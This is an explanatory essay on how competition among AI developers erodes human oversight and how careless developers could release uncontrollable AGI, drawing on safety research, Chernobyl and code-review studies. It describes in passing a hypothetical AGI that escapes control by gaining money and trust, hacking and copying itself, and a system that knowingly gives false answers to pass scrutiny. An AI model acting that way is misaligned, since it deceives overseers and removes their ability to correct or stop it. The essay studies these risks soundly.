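# Competitive Erosion of Human Oversight and Careless Developers as Sources of AGI Risk

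## What are the two risks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI, still hypothetical by most definitions, that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Much of the research on its dangers asks how a developer could build AGI without losing control of it. Even if that research succeeds, two things could go wrong. Competing developers could gradually give up human oversight of their systems, because oversight is slow and rivals with less of it do better. Or one careless developer could ignore known precautions and release a system that nobody can stop. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies AGI safety at the Astera Institute, describes both risks in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts that he first published in 2022 and was still revising in June 2026.

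### AGI and human oversight

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. Byrnes uses the term for an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done, using language, science and technology, roughly as adult humans and groups of humans can. An AGI in this sense could not solve every problem, since no algorithm can, but when it cannot solve one directly, it might build a tool or find a way around it. Byrnes points out that humans flew to the moon without having evolved a talent for it. As an example of what an AGI could do, he describes it writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention. He thinks that today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fall far short of this.

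Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prefer a threshold that is easier to measure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI systems by 2030. Byrnes would not call a system an AGI if it passed that test one task at a time but still needed people to keep a long project on track. Either kind of system could pose the two risks if it could act on its own in matters where people have trouble checking its work.

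Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Any part of this can fail while the rest still works. Engineers may see every answer a system gives but be unable to judge it. Shah and colleagues describe a system whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. A sound judgement can also come too late. The same researchers warn that if AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI systems, people may have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens, so they plan to have other AI systems do part of the overseeing. That preserves human oversight only to the extent that people can still use this help to see, judge and stop what a system does.

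### One team, one AGI

Technical AGI safety is research on how a team that wants to avoid a catastrophe can build and run an AGI without causing one. Byrnes starts from a deliberately narrow picture, in which a single team is trying to create a single AGI without an unintended catastrophe. His diagram has a red box around this problem and blue boxes outside it for other problems. His series does not deal with the problems in the blue boxes, though he calls them essential and strongly endorses other people's work on them.

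A team that wants no catastrophe could still cause one by accident. Programmers often write software that does things they never intended, and usually the result is a crash or a wrong number. But an AGI with an unintended aim could pursue that aim competently. It could earn money, win people's trust, break into other computers and copy itself onto them, and after that, switching off the original server would achieve little. An AGI is out of control, in this sense, when it pursues aims nobody chose and people can no longer correct or stop it. Byrnes regards human extinction as a real possibility in such a case.

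Byrnes compares AGI safety to nuclear engineering, where somebody has to find a safe method and everybody who builds a reactor has to use it. Enrico Fermi invented control rods, which hold a nuclear chain reaction in check, before he began to build the first reactor, and Byrnes would like AGI developers to follow the same order. He attributes the Chernobyl accident to people not following best practice, rather than to a lack of knowledge about how to control a chain reaction. The reactor's design also had serious faults, so the example supports his point less clearly than he suggests.

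Byrnes made the same point about AGI in a 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*. He said that even if a plan for safe AGI exists, the people who program the AGI might prefer "some better idea that doesn't actually work". Or everyone might know the plan and want to follow it, but lose ground over the years to competitors whose callous, profit-maximising AGIs make more money faster.

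### Many teams, many AGIs

Both risks arise when more than one team is building AGI. Byrnes sees them as two forms of the same worry about a "multi-polar, uncoordinated world", in which many parties have AGIs and no arrangement binds them all. He thinks the real world looks much more like this than like his box. When people tell him that "we" will simply stop if AGI proves too dangerous, he asks who "we" are, since thousands of AI researchers live all over the globe and disagree about nearly everything, and some work in secret military laboratories.

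In the gradual version, the world starts with many AGIs under good control. Byrnes expects that control to involve conservative behaviour, human involvement in decisions, and other measures that limit the AGIs' speed and capability. Competitors therefore feel pressure to replace "controlled AGIs" with "mostly-controlled AGIs", then with "slightly-controlled AGIs", and so on. For example, a firm whose AGI waits for a manager to approve every contract might lose customers to a firm whose AGI signs small contracts by itself. The first firm then drops the approval for small contracts too, and its rival responds by letting its AGI sign larger ones. Each step is defensible, and nobody at either firm ever decides to give up control of the AGI.

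Byrnes uses "controlled" in a narrow sense, for an AGI whose builders have a specific idea of what they want it to try to do and shape it accordingly. He contrasts this with a "social-instinct AGI", whose builders would give it innate drives modelled on the ones that produce compassion and respect for norms in humans. He expects competitive pressure to affect this approach too, with joyous and generous AGIs giving way to selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones, although a kind AGI might need less supervision and its owner might have less to gain by cutting corners. In his view, competition can wear away any safety feature that puts an AGI's owner at a disadvantage, and human oversight is especially vulnerable because people are slow.

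Economists and political scientists call this process a race to the bottom. Each competitor lowers a standard to keep up with the others, until all of them are below the level each would have preferred. In the standard example, two neighbouring states both want clean rivers and factories. One relaxes its pollution rules and a factory moves there. The other relaxes its own rules to win the factory back, and the first then relaxes its rules further. In the end, each state has about as many factories as before, and both rivers are dirty. Either state would return to the old rules if the other did too, but neither will go first. Shah and colleagues apply the phrase to AI when they call for broader agreement on standards, to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety".

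The sudden risk could come from a single careless or malicious actor, even if other developers maintain their standards. Byrnes reports that some people in the AGI safety community argue that if one such actor ever creates an unconstrained AGI that sets out to remake the world to suit its own aims, humanity is finished, even if larger actors already have safe, well-resourced AGIs trying to prevent it. He finds the argument plausible and hopes it is wrong. He writes that if it is right, he would not know what to do, because every option seems terrible. He treats the sudden risk as an open possibility, but presumes that the competitive pressure behind the gradual risk would exist in any world with many AGIs.

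The two risks also differ in how many developers have to fail. Oversight erodes across an industry when most of the serious competitors weaken it together, so a binding agreement among a handful of them might do much to stop the erosion. Carelessness by one small team could be enough for the second risk, and the agreement would not constrain a team that never signed it.

### Careless, malicious or unlucky

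A careless actor is a person, company or state that builds or runs dangerous AI without due precaution but doesn't intend harm. Byrnes reasonably mentions careless and malicious actors together, since an out-of-control AGI is just as dangerous when its maker meant well. A malicious actor wants the harm, and Byrnes's extreme case is a programmer who would like to kill everyone. A careless actor may be sincere, like the programmers in the podcast interview who trust that their own idea is better, and would be horrified by the result.

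A careful developer can also have an accident. Control rods made reactor accidents much less likely but still possible, and later designs that stay safe without intervention reduced the risk further. Byrnes expects AGI safety to develop similarly, with some methods better than others and few of them perfect. A team that used the best methods and still lost control of its AGI would be unlucky. Better research would make such accidents less likely, but it does little about a developer who ignores existing research.

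It may be hard to tell bad luck from carelessness in practice, because people would first need some agreement on what counts as "due precaution". Byrnes believes that nobody yet knows how to make a brain-like AGI that reliably tries to do what its makers want. If he is right, a team that built one tomorrow could not be careful in any useful sense, however many tests it ran, and the only cautious choice would be to wait. Developer carelessness becomes a separate risk from the unsolved technical problem only once there is a known method that a developer could fail to follow.

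Shah and colleagues classify the dangers of AI partly by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. The gradual erosion of oversight fits that description well, because if one of the two firms had kept its manager's approvals, it would have lost its customers and the rest of the market would have carried on. The careless developer is a poor fit, since changing that one developer's behaviour would prevent the disaster. The harm itself would probably count as misalignment, because the AGI would be doing what its developer never wanted. The only structural question is why a careless developer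 was in a position to build an AGI at all.

### How racing and carelessness feed each other

Competition can make a careful developer careless even if its beliefs about the danger stay the same. For example, a company might shorten its safety tests to match a rival's release date. After enough such cuts, it is running the sort of system that a reckless company would have built from the start.

Rivals' carelessness, or the expectation of it, also gives developers a reason to race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name, gives an example with two countries. One country's leaders believe there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if they build superintelligence first, and a 60 per cent chance if the rival does, because the rival is worse at safety. They also prefer a world order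 led by themselves. If they are sure that the rival will rush, rushing looks like the responsible choice, because it lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and leads to a world they think is better if humanity survives.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the rival. Carlsmith next supposes that the risk of extinction falls to 10 per cent if neither country rushes. If the rival is willing to wait, a country that rushes raises that risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and a preferred world order may well not be worth the increase. Another problem with using this reasoning to justify racing is that both sides can do so at once. Each may sincerely believe that it is the safer of the two, though at most one can be right, and both will then rush in the name of safety.

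Some actors do not reason this way. Carlsmith points out that an actor who thinks the danger isn't real may rush whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Such an actor risks causing an accident, and the belief that one exists is enough to give more cautious developers a reason to hurry.

### Brain-like AGI and today's models

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI", a future AI whose algorithms work on the same main principles as the ones that make humans intelligent, whether its developers copied them from neuroscience or found them independently. He expects it to learn by reinforcement, with programmers supplying a reward function, which is code that scores outcomes much as pain and the pleasure of eating do for a person. Unless programmers work out how to include something like compassion, he thinks the AGI will probably be callously indifferent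 to human welfare and far more ruthless than any current language model. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he predicted that today's type of model would stop improving before it became very powerful and dangerous. He said he might be wrong, and he wants researchers to prepare for both cases.

Others apply the same concerns to the systems that companies are already building. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind concentrate on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and see no fundamental barrier that would limit the current approach to human-level ability. How much this disagreement matters depends on the risk. Competition can erode oversight wherever oversight takes time or money and developers have rivals, and both conditions can hold for systems well short of AGI. One careless release could end in global catastrophe only if the system could keep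 going against everyone else's resistance, and Byrnes and the DeepMind researchers disagree about whether language models will ever be that capable.

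## Why are these risks called non-technical, and does the line hold?

These two risks are called non-technical because of what it would take to prevent them, even though an AGI that escapes human control looks like a technical failure. Suppose researchers publish a method for building a safe AGI. The method prevents a catastrophe only if every team that could cause one has heard of it, takes the danger seriously enough to use it, and can absorb any delay, expense or loss of capability. Research on learning algorithms doesn't bring about any of these conditions. If a team knows the method and ignores it, a clearer explanation probably won't help. Someone has to change what the team believes, what it wants or what it can do without consequences.

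In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger gave two reasons for expecting such teams. The first is that safety is expensive, and he expects keeping a human in the loop to become very expensive. The second is that safety from extinction is a common good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. A developer that delays its product by a year to make it safer bears the cost of the delay, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Developers therefore have too little reason to invest in safety, even if they understand the danger.

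The other kind of remedy is usually called AI governance. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, uses the term for both the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI and the policy work and research aimed at improving them. Governance can need plenty of engineering. For instance, inspectors who enforce a limit on training runs need some way to detect them. The problem is still non-technical because somebody could act safely and doesn't.

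### What went wrong at Chernobyl

Byrnes cites the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 as a case where people failed to use a known method, and the official explanation at the time was close to his. The Soviet scientist Valeriy Legasov told a meeting in Vienna that the reactor had drawbacks, but that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned them into a disaster, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted this view in its first report. Even then, Soviet officials acknowledged that flaws in the reactor's design had made the accident worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

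The advisory group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). According to the IAEA's summary, new information from Soviet studies led the group to shift emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. The group also described poor safety regulation and management throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

The fault in the rods is a particular problem for the analogy, because Byrnes uses control rods as his example of a solution. Operators at Chernobyl had to keep a minimum "reactivity margin", which expressed the absorption in the core as an equivalent number of control rods. The normal margin was 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. The Soviet industry had introduced these limits after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in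 1975. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, says in an account published by Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the limits were for managing how power was distributed in the core. They had no warning in the reactor's documentation that at a low margin the emergency shutdown system could have the opposite of its intended effect. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. As the rods went in, the graphite displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up for a few seconds.

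Dyatlov supervised the test that ended in the explosion, so he had a motive to blame the designers. He disputes even the later findings in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). But other sources confirm much of what he says about the operators' ignorance. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a retrospective on safety culture, includes a finding that the operators put the reactor in a dangerously unstable state without violating several vital rules, because nobody had formulated those rules. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* attributes the accident to a lack of safety culture and a poor design that the operators didn't know was dangerous. It adds that they also broke operating procedures.

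Byrnes is right that the basic physics of control was understood, but Chernobyl's designers had built the control system badly, and the operators could hardly follow a practice that nobody had explained to them. The accident better supports a slightly different claim, that a safety method works only if someone builds it correctly into a particular machine and tells the operators what the machine's limits are for. An AGI developer could install an off switch that fails when it is needed, and its staff might believe they were following best practice. Better engineering or a regulator who insisted on an independent test of the switch might prevent that.

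### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI risks partly by bad intent because they want to group together risks that call for similar countermeasures. Besides misuse, misalignment and structural risks, they have a fourth area, mistakes:

| Area | What happens | What drives it | Do the researchers address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
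| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The AI system is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI system directly causes harm with a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will | The world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems produce harm together, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls would have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar forces | No |

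An AI agent that runs a power grid might make the mistake of overloading a transmission line and burning it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes like this aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. They concede that severe harm is so unlikely partly because they count only harm to humanity as a whole as severe.

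The paper sets structural risks aside because an AI developer is poorly placed to address them. There are many such risks, each may need its own remedy, and the remedy is often a new norm or institution that no company can create alone. The paper doesn't dismiss these risks as unimportant, and it describes technical solutions as "only half of the picture", with effective governance as the complement. Competition that erodes human oversight is mostly a governance problem.

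A careless developer is as hard to place under misalignment or mistakes as under structural risks. Both definitions concern what the AI system does and knows, not whether its developer skipped the tests. The argument for setting mistakes aside also depends on someone doing the ordinary safety engineering, which a careless developer may not do. A malicious developer doesn't fit at all, because harm the developer intended is neither misuse nor misalignment under these definitions. The DeepMind researchers say that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. The scheme suits a company deciding what its own safety researchers should work on, and such a company naturally assumes that it means well and will apply what they find.

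### Structure as a perspective

The idea of structural risk predates the DeepMind paper. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of classifying every AI risk as either an accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways, or misuse, where a person uses it unethically. (Dafoe later co-authored the DeepMind paper.) They argued that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on one agent, such as an engineer who should have been more careful or a criminal who should never have had access.

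They instead ask how much the danger would fall if that one agent behaved differently, and they think that in many situations it would hardly fall at all. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. They also cite the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that generals had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians believe that this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

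Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example from AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. By their account, the engineers feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

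If those engineers had left the brake on, the victim would probably have survived, so the crash wasn't a purely structural harm. On DeepMind's definition it wouldn't be structural at all. But the same pressures would have acted on anyone in the engineers' jobs, so replacing them wouldn't have removed the temptation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can account for both facts because they treat structure as a perspective, a further set of questions to ask about any harm, including one that looks like a plain accident. Shah and colleagues made it a separate category, which is convenient for planning research but makes it easier to stop asking about incentives once a harm has been classified under misalignment or mistakes. This could easily happen with carelessness in AGI development.

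### Is safety mainly an institutional problem?

Some critics think that any scheme of this sort gives technical research too central a place. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, argued this in a March 2025 post, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He wrote that alignment, or making AI systems serve their operators' goals and intentions, would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and actors, and if everyone controlling powerful AI were benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions. Transformative technologies have tended to spread, and he thinks that once powerful AI does, some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

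He also compares AI to nuclear technology, but he considers weapons as well as reactors. Nuclear technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities, depending on what its users want, so he considers the "nuclear alignment" problem virtually solved. People still live in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Judging from the history of human conflict and engineering disasters, he thinks it very unlikely that the people who trigger an AI catastrophe will have been following the best safety practices of their day. He therefore wants the AI safety community to prioritize governments' capacity to regulate, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness. He also thinks the emphasis on alignment suits AI companies, since the systems they promise to align could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

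Casper argued in an earlier post that the period of acute danger from AI would end only under a regime that was exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment. Only the last condition is technical. Another critic, Jeffrey Snover, complains that people who talk about "AI safety" treat the AI as a whole system when it is only one component. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a fellow, summarises his advice as "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." Snover's point is less political than Casper's. He broadens the engineer's task to include everything around the model, but his advice still depends on a builder willing to do that work.

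Byrnes objected in the comments under Casper's post that safety requires solving the technical problem as well as the institutional ones. Casper replied that researchers are more likely than not already good enough at alignment, and referred Byrnes to his argument about best practice. Byrnes answered that telling people to neglect technical alignment is coherent if one believes the problem is already solved, but he strongly disagrees that it is. He agreed that people following best practice would probably not cause a catastrophe, but said it is still worth working out what best practice should be. He thinks humanity can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligence, or by both finding adequate safety practices and making sure the relevant parties follow them. He expects all three to be very hard.

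Casper's argument about best practice is limited. Disasters in mature industries often happen because somebody ignored a method that worked, but those industries had already found such a method. Their history is good evidence of how people treat safety rules, but very weak evidence of whether anyone has yet found rules that would work for AGI.

Byrnes's reply needs a qualification too. Suppose that superintelligence is coming anyway, and that things go well only if researchers find an adequate method and everyone who matters follows it. If the chance of finding the method is 90 per cent and the chance that everyone then follows it is 20 per cent, the chance of success is 18 per cent. Raising the chance of compliance by ten percentage points would add nine points to that figure, while raising the chance of finding a method by ten would add two. If both chances start at 20 per cent, raising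 either by ten points would add two. These numbers are invented, but they show that Casper's priorities could be right even if the technical problem is hard, provided that compliance is harder still. Neither kind of work is worth much, though, if the other fails completely.

Another commenter objected more radically that if people build powerful AI and succeed in aligning or controlling it, they will have help far more competent than any human. That greater intelligence may make most of today's coordination problems solvable. Safety would then be a challenge for a few decades at most, and many of its problems would be technical. Casper suspected that this view depends on institutions losing control to some small regime, which the commenter denied. Either way, competitors can strip away oversight before that help arrives, while they are still building these systems. Even a system that is good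 at arranging agreements is of little use if its owners don't want an agreement.

Byrnes and Casper disagreed partly about who holds the view Casper attacks. Byrnes said that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and races to the bottom. Casper was more interested in what people work on, and later said he was addressing the leading companies and their allies in particular. The DeepMind paper partly supports both, since it calls for governance but leaves structural risks out of scope.

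### When technical work changes incentives

The search for a method and the willingness to use it affect each other, though the arithmetic above treats them as separate. A cheaper method is easier to adopt, so a technical advance can reduce the pressure to cut corners. Another connection, which Shah and colleagues mention, is that if developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, regulators can demand that models meet a standard, even one that nobody can state very precisely.

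The influence can also be harmful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to be good for society. The valley exists because the developer may collect much of the profit from deployment but bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

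Suppose that a developer would gain $10 billion by deploying a system and lose $50 billion in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain $15 billion and lose $1,000 billion. Deployment is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but for society only if it is below 1.5 per cent. Every risk between these two figures is in the valley. If alignment researchers reduce the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, society is worse off than if they had made no progress, because a developer that would have kept the system in the laboratory now releases it, and society accepts an expected loss of $100 billion for a gain of $15 billion. If the researchers reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the release is worthwhile for society.

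Competition widens the valley. If the developer would also lose $10 billion in business to a rival by holding back, it would have $20 billion at stake and would deploy at any risk below 40 per cent. It would then deploy the system with a 30 per cent risk too.

A careless developer ignores the danger and would have released the system at 30 per cent risk anyway, so if it adopts the improvement, the risk falls to 10 per cent and everyone is better off. Alignment research backfires in this way only when the developer would otherwise have waited, out of caution or self-interest. Guest and colleagues assume in their example that the developer has a fairly accurate idea of the risk, but they note that a developer that misjudges it could also enter the valley without realising it.

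Guest and colleagues describe three other ways in which alignment work could increase large-scale risks. It can make AI systems more useful and therefore more profitable, which funds the development of more capable ones. It can make a malicious owner's system more obedient. It can also create a false sense of security. Their example is the Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which Microsoft released with blatant misalignment that existing techniques could apparently have reduced. They suggest the world may have been better off for the failure, because it made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm, and the same techniques might not have worked on more capable systems.

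These mechanisms are possibilities, not measurements of what alignment research has done. The three researchers say they haven't tried to assess how far developers escape the consequences of the risks they create. They are still confident that alignment work can be very beneficial overall if institutions take precautions. Many of the precautions they recommend are governance measures, such as outside audits and licences that let a regulator block a deployment.

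### A division of labour

The distinction between technical and non-technical problems is still useful for deciding who should do what. Byrnes makes a comparison with biology in his exchange with Casper. He says a virology institute in Wuhan still studies potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions, at biosafety level 2, and asks whether this means inventing level 4, the strictest, was a waste of time. He would have one group develop level 4 technology and make it as cheap and convenient as possible, a second press laboratories to use it, a third argue against doing such research at all for now, and others work to stop bioterrorists. These groups need different skills and can work at the same time.

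People working on the technical and non-technical risks still need to talk to each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want historians and social scientists to join the work on AI risk because many of them have spent their careers studying how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them. They add that these newcomers will have to work closely with technical experts to understand what AI systems can do. A regulator deciding whether a system is in the dangerous valley needs someone who can estimate its risk, and an engineer who has reduced that risk needs to know whether the reduction will change anyone's decision to deploy.

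A boundary drawn for convenience can become entrenched. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses how the boundaries of a research field have their own effects, which grow stronger when journals, funding bodies and university departments adopt them. A funder that paid only for work on one side of the boundary between technical and non-technical problems could easily miss an engineer who makes oversight cheap enough for a reluctant company to keep. The funder would also need another basis for dividing its money, since calling a problem technical doesn't show whether safety methods or people willing to use them are in shorter supply.

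## What does human oversight cost, and can research lower the price?

Human oversight takes a developer time and money, and it reduces what its AI system can achieve. In 2021 Byrnes pictured this trade-off as a dial on the AGI that can be turned to make it safer but less capable, or more capable but less safe. A safety-capabilities dial is any design or operating choice that trades safety against capability in this way.

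In one of Byrnes's examples, an AGI acts only on plans that people have studied and approved. It works more slowly than an AGI that acts at once, and it can't use plans too complicated for anyone to understand. Testing before release takes staff and computers away from building the next system. An AGI with no money, spare computers or open internet access gets less done, though its faults are also less likely to cause a catastrophe. An AGI that cautiously follows laws and customs will pass up some unusual actions that would have turned out well.

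Byrnes thinks that every approach to AGI will have some of these dials, so having one isn't enough reason to reject an approach. A handful of examples can't prove a claim about every approach, but these examples depend little on how an AGI works inside. Any team could test any AGI for another week. Skipping that week would reduce safety unless the tests couldn't reveal a problem or everyone was already certain that the system was safe. In the first case, cautious people would want to keep the system out of use altogether, which sacrifices even more capability. The second case seems a long way off. The argument is convincing as long as people are unsure whether their AGI is safe, but it doesn't show that the trade-offs are large. Some testing even makes a system more capable, because the team learns how it behaves. The trade-off starts when the team tests more than it would just to improve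 capability.

### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the speed, money or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It is zero if the safe version of a system is as good as any other. It is infinite if people know how to build an unsafe AGI but not a safe one, or if an unsafe AGI can do things that a safe one couldn't do with any amount of time and computing power. Byrnes would still consider a method with an infinite tax if the resulting AGI could at least help researchers make more powerful systems safe. If the tax is finite, he wants it as low as possible.

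*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a formal economic model of developers competing to build a dangerous technology. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

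### When agents speed up and reviewers don't

Human review can become a greater competitive disadvantage as AI agents get faster, even if the review itself doesn't change. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 60 minutes to do a piece of work and a person takes another 30 to review it fully, for a total of 90 minutes. A rival with the same agent does a tenth as much review, so it takes 63 minutes and is about 1.4 times as fast. If agents then become ten times faster but people still read at the same speed, the totals fall to 36 and 9 minutes, and the rival is 4 times as fast.

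| Speed of the agents | Cycle with full review | Rival's cycle | Rival's advantage | Full review as a share of the agent's working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 minutes | 63 minutes | 1.4 times | 50% |
| 10 times faster | 36 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 times | 500% |
| 100 times faster | 30.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 8.5 times | 5,000% |

The rival's advantage from cutting back on review grows as AI improves, up to a limit of 10 times when the agents' own work takes almost no time. To bring that advantage back to 1.4 times after the first speed-up, the careful company would have to shorten its full review from 30 minutes to 3 without making it less thorough, assuming the rival's review shrinks in proportion.

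The example also assumes that the agent is idle while it waits. The company could give it more work in the meantime, but it would then need more reviewers. In an eight-hour day, the original agent finishes 8 pieces of work, which take one person half a day to review. The faster agent finishes 80, enough to occupy five people full time. The company can accept delays or hire more reviewers, but each hour of the agent's work requires ten times as much review as before.

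*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint on oversight as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. Training, tools and hiring can increase C, but not as fast as AI can increase V. The paper cites patent offices as evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

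A software company ran into the same problem after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

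The company saw no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes even fell slightly. Perhaps the lost reviews added little, or perhaps the damage will take longer to appear. The researchers couldn't measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and they studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about using AI. But its managers had little visible reason to return to the old level of review.

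### Too many approvals

Adding approvals can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an automatic guard that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person may be clicking "approve" out of habit and miss the dangerous one. These results come from modelling rather than tests on people, but there is some evidence of this behaviour in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers may have been partly right to trust the agents more, because they could have learnt which mistakes agents rarely make, but the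 paper attributes the change to people getting used to approving under a growing workload.

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, concludes that companies should stop requiring human review of routine code. He calls the delay this review causes "an increasingly unacceptable tax on software teams" and says that human approval of AI-written code gives only an illusion of assurance. He proposes that other AI agents review routine code and that people review only high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which the law holds a named person responsible.

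Monperrus ran no new experiment, and much of his evidence is that agents can fix known software problems, which is different from catching another agent's hidden mistake. He recognises that a model may miss the errors typical of its own family, and his proposed safeguards include having several independent agents agree before a change is accepted. Their agreement might be enough for ordinary bugs, but it is less reassuring for AGI, where the main reason to involve a person is that the AI might have an aim nobody chose, and the reviewing AIs might have the same aim.

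### Will the tax keep rising?

Some safety problems get cheaper to handle as a technology matures, so the tax need not keep rising, as the review example might suggest. In a 2024 post, *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the tax vary with capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the investment in safety needed to avert the danger, divided by the investment in capability. At a tax of 10 per cent, developers spend ten cents on safety for every dollar they spend on capability.

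Some problems are "once-and-done". Once engineers have invented error-correcting codes, they can use them on any noisy signal with little extra effort, so the tax falls as the technology grows. Others are "ongoing", like computer security, where each advance gives attackers new ways to break in. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to have both kinds of problem, with a tax that peaks and then settles at a lower level. Human review in the example is an ongoing problem, since the time it takes relative to the agent's work rises in proportion to the agent's speed.

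Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Early AGI would have trouble building a power base or running a secret project inside a large AI company. By the time of strong superintelligence, researchers would probably have worked out much of the theory of safe AI, and might know how to build minds that need little supervision. In between, AI may automate research on capabilities faster than research on safety, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this. If he is right, the tax may later fall because systems are safe without human oversight, not because oversight takes fewer resources. Developers would first have to get through the period when the tax is highest.

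### Cheaper checks

Even a modest reduction in the cost of oversight could preserve a lot of it. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, simulated a supervisor who could hand a project to an AI or take it back, and trained the supervisor's policy to balance progress, risk and cost. In runs that began under AI control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 per cent below a baseline to 25 per cent above it reduced the share of time under human control from 76 to 13.7 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumed costs and an assumed benefit from checking, and the supervisor has no competitors. But they show how a small change in cost can change the choice between two nearly equal options.

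One way to reduce the human effort that oversight takes is to have a machine do the checking. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides human effort into specifying a task, breaking it up, checking the results and correcting errors. In Liang's model, all four grow in proportion to the size of the task, even though better agents reduce the effort per decision. Liang admits that this proportionality follows largely from the model's assumptions. The most useful exception is work that a machine can test for correctness, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The time a person spends checking then need not grow with the output, though someone still has to specify what the proof should establish.

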